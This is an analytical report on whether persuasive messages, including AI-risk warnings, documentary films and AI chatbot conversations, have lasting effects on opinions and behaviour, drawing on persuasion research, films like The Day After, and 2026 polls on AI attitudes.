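Just after watching Paul Christiano's lecture, Tom put the chance of an AI takeover at 60%. A month later, he might still say 60%, or he might have returned to his original 10%. The fifth premise is that the change lasted. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin expected their listeners to return to their earlier views, and research on other subjects suggests that most changes fade within weeks. But a few have lasted for months, including some that followed a single ten-minute conversation.

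### A formula for fading

A simple formula describes a change that partly fades and partly stays:

*E(t) = E0 × [p + (1 − p)e^(−kt)]*

- **E0** is the effect straight after the message, and **E(t)** is what remains t days later.
- **p** is the share of the effect that never fades, from 0 to 1.
- **k** sets how fast the rest fades. The temporary part halves every 0.69/k days (e is the constant 2.718).

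Suppose a talk raises people's average estimate of the danger by 6 points, about as much as the Harvard event did. If k is 0.1, the temporary part of that increase halves roughly every week. The table shows how much of the increase remains if the lasting share is 5% or 50%.

| Days after the talk | Almost all fades (p = 0.05) | Half lasts (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
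| 7 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

Persistence is E(t) divided by E0, so after 30 days it is about 10% in the first case and 52% in the second. The day after the talk, the two cases differ by only about a quarter of a point, which is too little for an ordinary survey to detect. A follow-up the next morning therefore gives almost no information about whether a change will last.

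A single later follow-up can mislead too. If 40% of an effect remains after a month, that 40% may be permanent or may still be fading toward zero. Researchers need at least two follow-ups to tell which. They also need to look at individual changes, because an average persistence of 50% could mean that everyone kept half of their change or that half the audience kept all of it.

### The army film that worked better later

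One of the first studies to check how long effects last found that some grew over time, although the formula assumes that they shrink. During the Second World War, the psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested a propaganda film on American soldiers. They surveyed some viewers five days after the film and others after nine weeks, and compared both groups with soldiers who had not seen it. By nine weeks, viewers had forgotten many of the film's facts, but on some questions the gap between their opinions and those of non-viewers had widened. The researchers named this the sleeper effect when they published the results in 1949.

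Hovland first proposed that soldiers distrusted the film because of its source, then forgot the source but remembered the message. In later experiments, however, people could still name an untrustworthy source when asked. Hovland then suggested that the source stops coming to mind when people think about the subject. Other psychologists, who ran 17 experiments in the 1980s, proposed that both the message and the doubt fade, but the doubt fades faster.

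In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined 72 data sets to see how often this happens. The table shows how far opinions moved between the first measurement after the message and a later one. A positive number means movement towards the message.

| What people received | Later movement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| A message from a credible source | −0.21 |
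| A message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

People who had a reason to doubt the message became more favourable over time, but so did people who had received no message. On average, then, the message didn't cause the rise. A researcher who had followed only the first group would have wrongly reported a sleeper effect.

Sleeper effects did occur under fairly narrow conditions, although the average doesn't show them. The arguments had to be persuasive on their own, and the reason for doubt had to be strong enough to cancel their effect at first. People also had to learn of that reason after the message, and to be motivated and able to think about the arguments when they heard them.

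For example, suppose Dana finds Christiano's argument convincing, but decides to ignore it after her brother tells her that Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Six weeks later, she may remember the argument without thinking of the board seat. If she had known about the seat beforehand, she might never have considered the argument carefully enough to remember it.

Campaigners shouldn't count on this, because a warning from someone the audience trusts, such as Geoffrey Hinton, is more likely to follow the pattern in the first row of the table and lose some of its effect. The evidence also comes mostly from university students reading short texts, and only 8% of the data sets used film or slides.

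### Advertisements that work for days

Political advertising provides some of the best evidence on how quickly persuasion fades, because researchers know when the advertisements ran and can poll voters every day. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment from the opening months of a 2006 campaign for governor. The researchers randomly chose when television advertisements for the incumbent would start in each area and how many would run. A week in which the average household saw ten advertisements raised his support by about five percentage points, but the researchers found no sign of that rise a week later.

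In *How Quickly We Forget* (2013), Hill, Lo and colleagues matched interviews with about 12,000 Americans in the autumn of 2000 to the presidential campaign advertisements that had run in each person's area. Half of an advertisement's effect was gone after about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives, half was gone after one or two days, and the researchers found no lasting effect.

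The four-day figure is uncertain. When the researchers fitted different curves to the presidential data, the time for half the effect to disappear ranged from two to eleven days. The curves that fitted best fell steeply for a few days and then flattened out, with about 5% to 10% of the effect left after six weeks. That resembles the "almost all fades" column above, though the early decline is faster. Hill and his co-authors couldn't randomly assign who saw the advertisements, but their results agree with those of Gerber and colleagues' randomized experiment.

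Hill and colleagues explain the pattern by two ways of forming an opinion. Some people adjust their view as they hear each point and remember the result, even after they forget the points. Others work out an answer only when someone asks, from whatever comes to mind. If Dana is in the second group, she will answer with the film in mind on the night she sees *The AI Doc*, but a month later she will think of the chatbot that does her invoices. Her answer will then change back without anyone having argued her out of it.

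The second way seems more common. In an experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, arguments about urban growth changed people's opinions, but most of the change had faded after 21 days. The exception was a small group who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think hard.

A short-lived effect can still matter if it comes just before a decision. Hill and colleagues found that advertisements from the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect on actual votes per viewing as those from the previous six weeks. A warning about AI that fades in a week could affect a vote held that week, but it would do little for a bill that takes two years to pass.

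The effect of a film about AI could last longer than that of a thirty-second campaign advertisement, because a feature film gives viewers far more material and most voters already had opinions about the candidates. But the film's viewers, like voters, also see many other messages on the subject afterward, which could shorten the effect.

### What happens when someone answers back

An effect can disappear because time passes or because people hear the opposing case. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) separated these two causes in a survey experiment on climate change. The researchers surveyed Americans four times, and 2,898 people completed the last survey. According to MPR News' *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022), participants first read an accurate science article.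 In the second and third surveys, some read another science article, some read an opinion piece sceptical of climate science, and some read about the political dispute.

The science articles made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, even among Republicans and people who had denied that humans are warming the planet. Both effects faded with time. The sceptical opinion pieces weakened them further, but articles about the political dispute did not.

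If AI is similar, an essay by Yann LeCun arguing that the danger is imaginary would undo more of a film's effect than a news report about senators disagreeing over regulation. It might undo even more than the climate sceptics did, because LeCun is a leading AI researcher and experts in the field are divided.

In another experiment that Hill and colleagues describe, a researcher told people one new position of an invented candidate each week and asked for their opinion of the candidate each time. Their answers depended mainly on the position they had heard that week. Similarly, an audience that hears a warning in March and a rebuttal in April may end up close to where it started, but would have ended up worried if it had heard the rebuttal first.

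Changing back is not always a failure, because people may have heard a good reply to a bad argument rather than forgotten a good one. A survey would record the same fall in concern in both cases, but researchers could tell them apart by asking people what they remember of the warning and what they have heard since.

A factual message about the climate can keep part of its effect for weeks. Altiorem, an online research library, summarises an experiment in which Americans read that climate scientists agree about climate change. About 40% of the effect remained after 26 days. The effect was strongest among people who had been doubtful or dismissive about climate change.

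### Ten minutes on the doorstep

Some of the most durable changes on record followed conversations. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports a test in Miami of a method that campaigners had developed to reduce prejudice against transgender people. At the door, a canvasser asked the voter's opinion of a law against discrimination and showed a video with arguments on both sides. The canvasser then asked the voter to recall being judged for being different, and to consider whether transgender people's experience was similar. Each conversation took about ten minutes.

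The researchers randomly assigned other voters to a conversation about recycling. They had recruited everyone for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys, with a few questions about transgender people among dozens of others. This made it hard for people to guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

The conversation made voters feel about 10 points warmer towards transgender people, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the recycling conversation did. Those voters were still clearly more accepting three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. The result was especially welcome because the journal *Science* had retracted an earlier article about the same organisation's canvassing.

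The conversation had no effect on support for the law in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the comparison group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question. From the third survey on, voters who had the conversation were more supportive than the comparison group, by 0.36 points at six weeks and 0.30 at three months on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers recorded their suspicion before the third survey, but only after the first two had found no effect.

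In the six-week survey, everyone also saw an advertisement attacking laws of this kind. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained. By three months, the advertisement's effect had disappeared, but the conversation's had not.

### Conversations with an AI

Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found an even steadier effect. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then argued against it for about eight minutes, while a comparison group talked to the model about a neutral topic. In the first study, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100. This gap had not changed significantly ten days or two months later.

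The effects of conversations about politics have lasted less well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), language models tried to persuade British adults on hundreds of political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

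The longest follow-up is by some of the same researchers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in written conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. They questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months later, most of them after about ten months.

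| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect months later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

Only the 1.9 is statistically distinguishable from zero, and its margin of error runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the true share left could be anywhere from a few per cent to about a quarter. In a separate test, the researchers had asked people to donate to a charity. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

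If 40% of the effect remains after 30 days and 14% after 300, as in the two political studies, the formula gives a lasting share p of about 0.14 and a temporary part that halves about every 17 days. This is only an approximation, because the studies used different AI models and different issues. Still, it shows how much a one-month follow-up can overstate the lasting effect, since a researcher who stopped at 30 days could have taken 40% for the lasting share.

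### People who don't come back

Participants who skip the later surveys can distort estimates of how long a change lasts, just as missing surveys may have distorted the Harvard result. Suppose 100 people watch a film about AI danger, and half are gripped and half are bored.

| Viewers | Rise that night | Rise left after a month | Number who answer again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gripped | 10 points | 5 points | 45 |
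| 50 bored | 2 points | 0 points | 15 |

Across the whole audience, the average rise was 6 points and 2.5 points remain, so 42% of the rise actually lasted. But among the 60 people who answer again, an average of 3.75 points remains. A researcher who divides that by the original 6 will report that 63% lasted.

She can get a better estimate by comparing those 60 people's answers with their own earlier ones. Their average rise on the night was 8 points, which gives 47%. That is closer to the truth but still too high. Hackenburg and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a 2026 study where roughly 30% of people did not return.

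Dropout distorts the results more when it differs between the groups. If a warning annoys sceptics so much that they ignore the next survey, while a video about volcanoes annoys nobody, the remaining viewers of the warning will look more worried than the volcano group even if the warning had no effect. In the 2026 study, people returned at the same rate after talking to an AI as after talking to a human.

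Researchers can also check whether an effect holds under a pessimistic assumption about the people who dropped out. Costello and colleagues assumed that the missing 14% had gone straight back to their original belief. The effect shrank, but it was still 12.7 points. A harsher test would be to assume that the missing people had come to believe the conspiracy theory more strongly than before, but there is little reason to expect that.

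### Why some changes last

| Message | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements, 2006 race for governor | The following week | None detected |
| Television advertisements, 2000 presidential race | 6 weeks | About 5–10% |
| Statement that climate scientists agree | 26 days | About 40% |
| AI conversation about politics, 2025 study | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI conversation about politics, 2026 study | About 10 months | 14% |
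| Human conversation about politics, 2026 study | About 10 months | 5% (could be none) |
| AI conversation about a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Doorstep conversation about transgender people | 3 months | Still clearly present |

Part of the variation comes from the delay. The effects in the last two rows might have been much smaller if measured after ten months. But the conversations about conspiracy theories kept more of their effect after two months than the political ones in the 2025 study did after one month, so something else must also matter.

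The usual explanation for a lasting change is that people thought carefully. The Miami canvassers asked voters to explain their views, draw on their own experience and say whether the exercise had changed their minds, all of which should make people think harder. However, Broockman and Kalla warned that they couldn't be certain this was why the effect lasted. The 2026 study makes this explanation look weaker, because its participants also had to read arguments and reply to them, often for longer, yet almost none of the human persuaders' effect lasted. The AI's effect also did not fade faster than the humans', even though its long, rapid messages left people less time to think of objections.

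Tailoring an argument to each person might make its effect last longer. Costello and colleagues think that standard rebuttals of conspiracy theories fail because each believer has different evidence, and their AI answered the evidence each person gave. But it did this for everyone it tried to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of a standard rebuttal would have faded sooner. In the 2025 study, giving the AI information about the person added only 0.4 points to the immediate effect. A speaker can adapt to an audience when taking questions after a talk, which a film can't do.

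How long a change lasts may depend largely on the kind of opinion. If someone thinks the moon landings were staged because the flag moved, learning that the astronauts were twisting the pole permanently removes that reason. But a person's view on housing policy depends on many considerations, and different ones may come to mind next month. If so, a film about AI could permanently correct a specific belief, such as the idea that engineers write every rule a chatbot follows, while its effect on viewers' general worry disappears.

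Opposing messages probably explain some of the rapid fading in elections, where each side answers the other daily. They can't explain all of it, since the effect of the science articles on climate beliefs also faded with time. The effect of the Miami conversations survived an attack advertisement, so a change can last even after people hear from the other side.

Some of the apparent durability could come from how researchers measured it. The people in Miami were unusually cooperative. Researchers had invited 68,378 voters, of whom 1,825 completed the first survey and 501 later came to the door. In the conspiracy study, participants answered the same question about their own theory each time, and some may have remembered what the researchers hoped to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That seems right for most participants,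 since few people would remember after ten months which way a stranger had tried to sway them.

The durable changes each followed a single conversation, but repetition can sustain a weaker effect. Suppose a news story about AI danger raises a reader's concern by 1 point, and the effect halves every week. If she reads one such story a week, her concern just after each story will be 1, 1.5, then 1.75 points above where it started, approaching 2. If the stories stop, almost all of the increase will be gone in a month. Hill and colleagues make the same point about propaganda and political advertising, which can have lasting effects because they don't stop. Reminders may also strengthen memory. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports that reminders, including a repeat of the original message ten days later, helped people resist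 misleading claims for longer.

### What this means for AI warnings

No published study of a warning about AI danger seems to have questioned the same people again weeks or months later. The Harvard survey ended on the night of the event, and the experiments with headlines, articles and the Doomsday packet measured effects in the same session. The Existential Risk Observatory wrote that about half of such effects tend to persist, but it took that figure from earlier research on other messages and said it had not studied duration itself.

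A single talk or film may keep less than half of its effect. The closest comparisons are other one-way messages, such as advertisements and statements about the climate, which kept between 5% and 40% of their effect after about a month. At those rates, the Observatory's average rise of 6.8 points would shrink to between 0.3 and 2.7 points. A gripping film might keep more of its effect, and some researchers have followed up viewers of films about other dangers.

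The duration of a change is also hard to measure for AI because the comparison group keeps hearing about the subject. Suppose a film raises viewers' average estimate of the danger from 10% to 16%, where it stays for a year. Meanwhile, news stories raise the comparison group's estimate from 10% to 14%. The measured effect falls from 6 points to 2, even though the viewers' average hasn't dropped. In this case, much of the film's effect was to raise viewers' estimates sooner than the news would have.

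This could easily happen, since more people in the Observatory's second round of surveys than in its first named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any warning. To avoid mistaking this for fading, researchers would have to report each group's average at every survey, as well as the difference between the groups.

Researchers would also need many more participants than most studies of AI warnings have had. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 6-point effect with 80% probability takes about 390 people in each group. Once half the effect has faded, detecting the remaining 3 points takes about 1,570. If 30% of people drop out before the final survey, the study would have to start with about 2,240 in each group. If only 14% of the effect remained, as it did after the AI conversations about politics, about 20,000 people in each group would have to complete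 the final survey. Asking everyone for an estimate before the film would reduce these numbers, perhaps by half, because researchers could then allow for how worried each person was to begin with.

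## What warning films about other dangers did

Researchers have surveyed viewers of films about nuclear war and climate change days or weeks after they watched, and in a few cases also checked their behavior. Most of the films changed less than their makers had hoped, even though some drew far larger audiences than *The AI Doc* did in cinemas.

### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama in which nuclear missiles strike Kansas and Missouri and many of the survivors die of radiation sickness. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's public reception, reports that about 100 million people watched it, more than half of American adults. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he did not want to "preach to the converted". He hoped to reach people waiting for a repeat of the sitcom *The Flying Nun*, and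 with an audience that size he must have reached many of them.

Predictions about how *The Day After* would affect the public were largely wrong. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, an agreement by the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals, expected the film to win them support. Supporters of Ronald Reagan's nuclear policy feared that it would cause panic. Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reported telephone surveys of 510 Americans just before the broadcast and 418 just after. There was no change in support for a freeze or in opinions about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be.

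The one clear change favoured Reagan. When people were asked whether he or Walter Mondale, who was seeking the Democratic nomination, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, the share who declined to say rose from 47% to 58%. The researchers thought people were rallying round the president. But as soon as the film ended, ABC interviewed Reagan's Secretary of State, George Shultz, who said nuclear war was "simply not acceptable" and that American policy had long been based on this, so some of the people surveyed afterwards may have been reacting to him.

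The surveys were also too small to rule out a modest effect. Coppock's figure for a typical article or video is a rise of five points. If half the public holds an opinion and the true share rises by that much, two surveys of this size will miss the change about two times in three.

### Why fear of war did not become support for a freeze

Linden Nelson and Charles Slem tested the film's effect over a longer period. They gave 370 university students a questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and again ten days after it, without revealing the purpose. They asked who had seen the film only after the second questionnaire. Nelson and Slem (1984) reported in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* that students who had watched the film became more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, while the others did not. Attitudes to arms control stayed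 the same in both groups.

Nelson and Slem's explanation is that those attitudes depended on several beliefs, most of which the film never addressed. A student might think all of the following:

- A nuclear war would be horrible.
- The Soviet Union would cheat on any agreement.
- America is safer if it has more weapons than its rival.

A student who held all three beliefs would still oppose a freeze, however much the film might strengthen the first. Reagan reasoned the same way two days after the broadcast, when he said that nuclear war would be horrible, "which is why we're doing what we're doing".

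Support also had little room to grow, because campaigners had won over most of the public before the film was shown. By 1982, as many as eight in ten Americans favoured a freeze, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. Fear that war was imminent had also peaked that year, according to a master's thesis by Powell.

A third group was harder to persuade for a different reason, as its members had already taken sides on disarmament. Overpeck describes a television news programme's interviews with two families, one in favour of disarmament and one against. Both thought the film opposed nuclear deterrence. The first family welcomed it as a slap in the face for the complacent, while the second called it propaganda. Neither could name a scene that supported their view.

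### Watching the film and living through the controversy

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Unlike Adams, they found substantial changes in how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds, how they felt about it, how likely they thought it was, and whether they intended to act to prevent it. They argued that pollsters had missed these changes by asking mainly about government policy.

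This explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Adams also asked about the likelihood of war and found no change. The timing may explain the rest. The film had been in the news for weeks, so the people Adams surveyed just before the broadcast had already been exposed to most of the controversy, and any effect it had on their views would already have been in his baseline. Schofield and Pavelchak began earlier, so they could detect more of that effect.

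They also found many of the same changes in people who hadn't watched the film, and suggested that the publicity was partly responsible. This makes the film's effect hard to define. Suppose concern rises from 5 to 7 out of 10 among viewers and from 5 to 6.5 among non-viewers. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives 0.5, a fair estimate of the effect of watching the film. But if non-viewers grew more worried because everyone was arguing about the film, its broadcast raised concern by 2 points among viewers and 1.5 among everyone else. If they grew more worried because American missiles were due to arrive in West Germany, the film didn't cause the 1.5-point rise. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

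Campaigners generated much of the publicity. Freeze groups obtained advance copies and sent local activists kits for organising viewing parties. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. Another campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Journalists also made the audience seem more distressed than the evidence justified, often starting their reports with distraught viewers even when they had interviewed as many calm ones. Counsellors had prepared for a surge in calls to their hotlines, but few came. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) reports a survey of parents the following night. Older children were more upset than younger ones, as the researchers had expected, but the film was not very upsetting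 overall.

Schofield and Pavelchak found that after the film people, especially viewers, were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, even though respondents felt less able to prevent a war and less hopeful that they would survive one or even want to. Under Kim Witte's model of fear, we would expect such people to give up. Steyaert (1985) predicted this in *When Imagination Defies Television*, reasoning that the film frightened viewers without giving them a clear way to remove the threat.

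Intentions are easier to change than behaviour, though. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) published a fuller version of the research Adams had presented in *Before and after the day after*. They also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement.

The film's most important viewer may have been Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and later wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on foreign policy, since Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe and sped up research into missile defence. The film may have influenced him slowly, but that autumn the Soviet military also came close to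 mistaking a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. Nobody can separate the film's effect from that of the other frightening events by looking at one president.

### A climate film that made climate change seem less likely

In Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current and causes an ice age within days. Researchers questioned cinemagoers as they entered and again as they left. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) matched each person's before and after answers for 1,118 people in six German cities, and *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) did the same for 301 people in Norwich.

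| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: climate change is "very probable" | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Germany: climate change is rather or very improbable | 9.0% | 11.4% |
| Norwich: likelihood of experiencing climate change in one's lifetime (1–8) | 5.55 | 5.32 |
| Norwich: concern about climate change (1–5) | 4.20 | 4.39 |

In Norwich, people left the cinema more concerned about climate change but less likely to think they would experience it. Asking about only one of these would have made the film look like either a success or a failure.

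Reusswig and his co-authors had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable. They suggest that viewers came in thinking of climate change as slow warming, saw a sudden ice age, and became less sure that climate change in this new sense would happen. About 80% thought the film exaggerated something scientifically sound, but they had no way of knowing which parts were exaggerated. One man in Norwich said the film would have had a stronger impact if he had known how scientific it was.

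Concern rose modestly, and not only about climate change. In Norwich, 26% of viewers became more concerned about climate change, 12% became less concerned and 61% gave the same answer. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film is about neither. As with the students who read about nuclear power, a general bad feeling may have affected several judgments.

Both teams followed up some viewers about a month later. Of 99 Germans who answered the question about probability all three times, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 straight afterwards and 33 a month later, so most of the fall lasted. In Norwich, 11 people came to discussion groups, where several said their concern had faded as they got on with daily life. These were small groups of volunteers in two countries, and neither study had a comparison group, so the results don't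 establish that doubts outlast worry in general.

### Comparing viewers with everyone else

The American results look more encouraging for filmmakers. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies how people respond to climate change, surveyed the public a week before the film's release and again four weeks later. In a later essay, *The Day After Tomorrow*, he reported that 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could cause a new ice age. He concluded that a film can have a social impact "at scale".

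Leiserowitz allowed for self-selection by comparing viewers with non-viewers of similar backgrounds and politics, and the differences remained. But two Democrats of the same age and education can still differ in how much they care about the climate, and the one who cares more may be more likely to see the film. In Germany, 36% of viewers gave an interest in the climate as a reason for coming. In Norwich only 5% did, while 74% said they had liked the trailer, so this problem is probably bigger in some places than in others.

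Even if the film caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised the share of concerned people nationally by only 1.1 points, since about 10% of Americans saw it.

The American and European findings may conflict less than they seem to. Americans became more likely to accept the particular events in the film, such as an ice age, whereas the German question was about climate change in general. More than 90% of the Germans already considered climate change probable, so that share had far more room to fall than to rise. Leiserowitz had predicted his result, according to a summary of his funding on Grantome, a database of research grants. He expected the film to replace the idea of gradual warming with one of sudden catastrophe.

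As with *The Day After*, some of the effect came from publicity. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that visits to websites about global warming rose from ten days before the film's release until 19 days after it. The early visitors were responding to trailers, news reports and arguments about a film that almost none of them had seen. Some organisations launched their websites on the day of release and missed this early interest.

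### From good intentions to action

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) resembles "The AI Dilemma" more closely than either disaster film does, because it is mostly a recording of a slide lecture by former American vice president Al Gore. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that watching it increased people's knowledge of the causes of global warming, their concern about it and their willingness to reduce their own emissions. A month later, that willingness had not led to action.

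The economist Grant Jacobsen studied purchases of carbon offsets, payments that fund emissions cuts elsewhere, instead of survey answers. He compared areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with areas further away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases in the nearby areas rose by 50% relative to the others. The film is a likely cause because purchases in the two kinds of area had followed similar patterns at other times, although cinemas may have chosen to show it where people already cared more about the environment. Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

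Both results can be true. A small minority of the audience can produce a 50% rise in something few people do, and a survey of ordinary viewers could easily miss that minority.

That audience was probably sympathetic already. A blogger on Big Think predicted this when the film opened, noting that few Republicans had gone to see *Fahrenheit 9/11*, a documentary attacking George W. Bush. The blogger expected the climate film to have more influence through the news, where it was already getting much more attention than a report by the United Nations' climate panel had.

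Researchers can avoid the problem of sympathetic audiences by randomly assigning who watches a film. Matilda Dunn, Morena Mills and Diogo Veríssimo did this with an episode of *Blue Planet II*, a 2017 BBC series about the oceans that many people credit with turning the British public against plastic. People assigned to watch the episode learned more about the environment than those who watched something else, but they were no less likely to choose products in plastic packaging.

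This doesn't prove that the series had no effect on the use of plastic. Participants watched only one episode, and anyone who had followed the news about the series might have changed their habits before the experiment began. Assigned viewers also differ from an ordinary audience because some of them wouldn't have chosen to watch. Their answers show what would happen if a school played the film to every pupil. To learn what a release achieved, a filmmaker needs a study of people who chose to buy a ticket, ideally compared with people who wanted to see the film but hadn't yet had the chance.

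### When a film gives people a reason to meet

The best evidence that a film contributed to a change in policy concerns *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary about fracking (forcing fluid into rock to release gas). The sociologist Ion Bogdan Vasi and three colleagues found that online searches, social media posts and news coverage about fracking increased after the film's release. In states above the Marcellus Shale, a large gas field in the eastern United States, local screenings contributed to protests, which made towns more likely to suspend fracking.

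The screenings were not randomly assigned. Activists probably showed the film where they already had supporters, and those towns might have protested anyway. The researchers could compare places and follow the order of events, but they couldn't completely rule out that possibility. It is also hard to separate the film's persuasive effect from the effect of bringing concerned neighbours into one room, where an organiser can collect their names.

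The freeze groups had tried something similar with their viewing parties in 1983. In Lawrence, Kansas, where part of *The Day After* is set, more than 500 people attended a candlelit vigil, and the mayor offered to host a summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader, but no summit took place there. A town council has no say over nuclear missiles, though it can suspend drilling within its borders.

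### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Film | What changed | What changed little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | Anxiety, belief that nuclear war would be harmful, intentions to act | Support for a freeze, attitudes to arms control |
| *The Day After Tomorrow* | Concern rose, but in Europe belief in climate change fell | Concern about poverty, AIDS and terrorism |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* | Knowledge, concern, willingness to act, offset purchases for two months | Action a month later, repeat purchases |
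| *Blue Planet II* | Knowledge | Choice of plastic packaging |
| *Gasland* | Searches, news coverage, local protests and suspensions of fracking | Not measured |

Films mostly changed what people felt and knew, and had less effect on their policy views or habits. The experiments with written AI warnings showed a similar pattern for policy views.

Trippenbach and colleagues take a more favourable view of *The Day After*, which they say influenced public opinion and policy. They argue that it would be harder for an AI film to do this, because people in 1983 already had a vivid idea of nuclear war. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in Europe and Asia, but nobody has a comparable memory of an AI takeover.

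The surveys undermine the first half of this argument, at least for opinions about policy. The second half is more plausible, but the film's audience was American, and no city on the American mainland had been bombed. Most viewers under forty had no memories of the war. If nuclear war was still vivid to them, that may help explain why the film changed so little, because it told them what they already knew. A film about AI could have more effect on people who have never pictured the danger.

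A warning film could also make viewers doubt the danger, as *The Day After Tomorrow* did in Germany. Viewers had some idea of what a changing climate would look like, and the film showed a more extreme version. They have even less knowledge to judge by when a film shows an AI seizing control of factories. One man in Norwich said the climate film had affected him no differently from a horror film about zombies, which had left him wondering for a month how he would survive.

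The disagreement over AI is also different. In 1983, both sides accepted that a nuclear war would be a disaster and argued about how to prevent one. Many people doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe at all, so an AI film has more to gain by changing beliefs. But if it succeeds, AI companies may reply as Reagan did, agreeing that the danger is real and arguing that this is why a careful company should build the technology first. A film that only frightens viewers doesn't prepare them to answer that argument.

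No AI film has yet produced anything like the national argument over *The Day After* in 1983. *The AI Doc* sold about a thousandth as many cinema tickets as *The Day After* had viewers, and people stream it in different weeks. It is therefore less likely to affect people who never watch it, and much of the earlier film's effect seems to have been on such people.

Campaigners could try to copy *Gasland* by holding local screenings, and the discussion guide for *The AI Doc* would help. The closest local equivalent of a gas well is a data centre, which a council may be able to block. But the company can build it in another town, and a resident who objects to the noise or the electricity bills may have no opinion about whether AI will escape human control.

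## From worry to public demand and action

The sixth premise is that the change affected what people want or do. In the autumn of 2026, most Americans polled said that AI was bad for society and that keeping it under human control was an important job for the government. But few counted AI among the issues they most wanted politicians to deal with.

### Worried about AI, but more worried about prices

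ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October 2026, according to 650 KENI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). Of those surveyed, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, ABC News reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The table shows how many people saw a "high risk" of each danger.

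| Danger | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Other polls that autumn found similar unease. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was moving too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

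AI looks like a lower priority when pollsters ask people to choose between issues. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau (2026) reported that 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, compared with 60% for inflation and the cost of living, 44% for jobs and the economy, and 38% for health care. These figures add up to more than 100%, so people could name several issues, and most still left AI out. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) also reported that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led the list.

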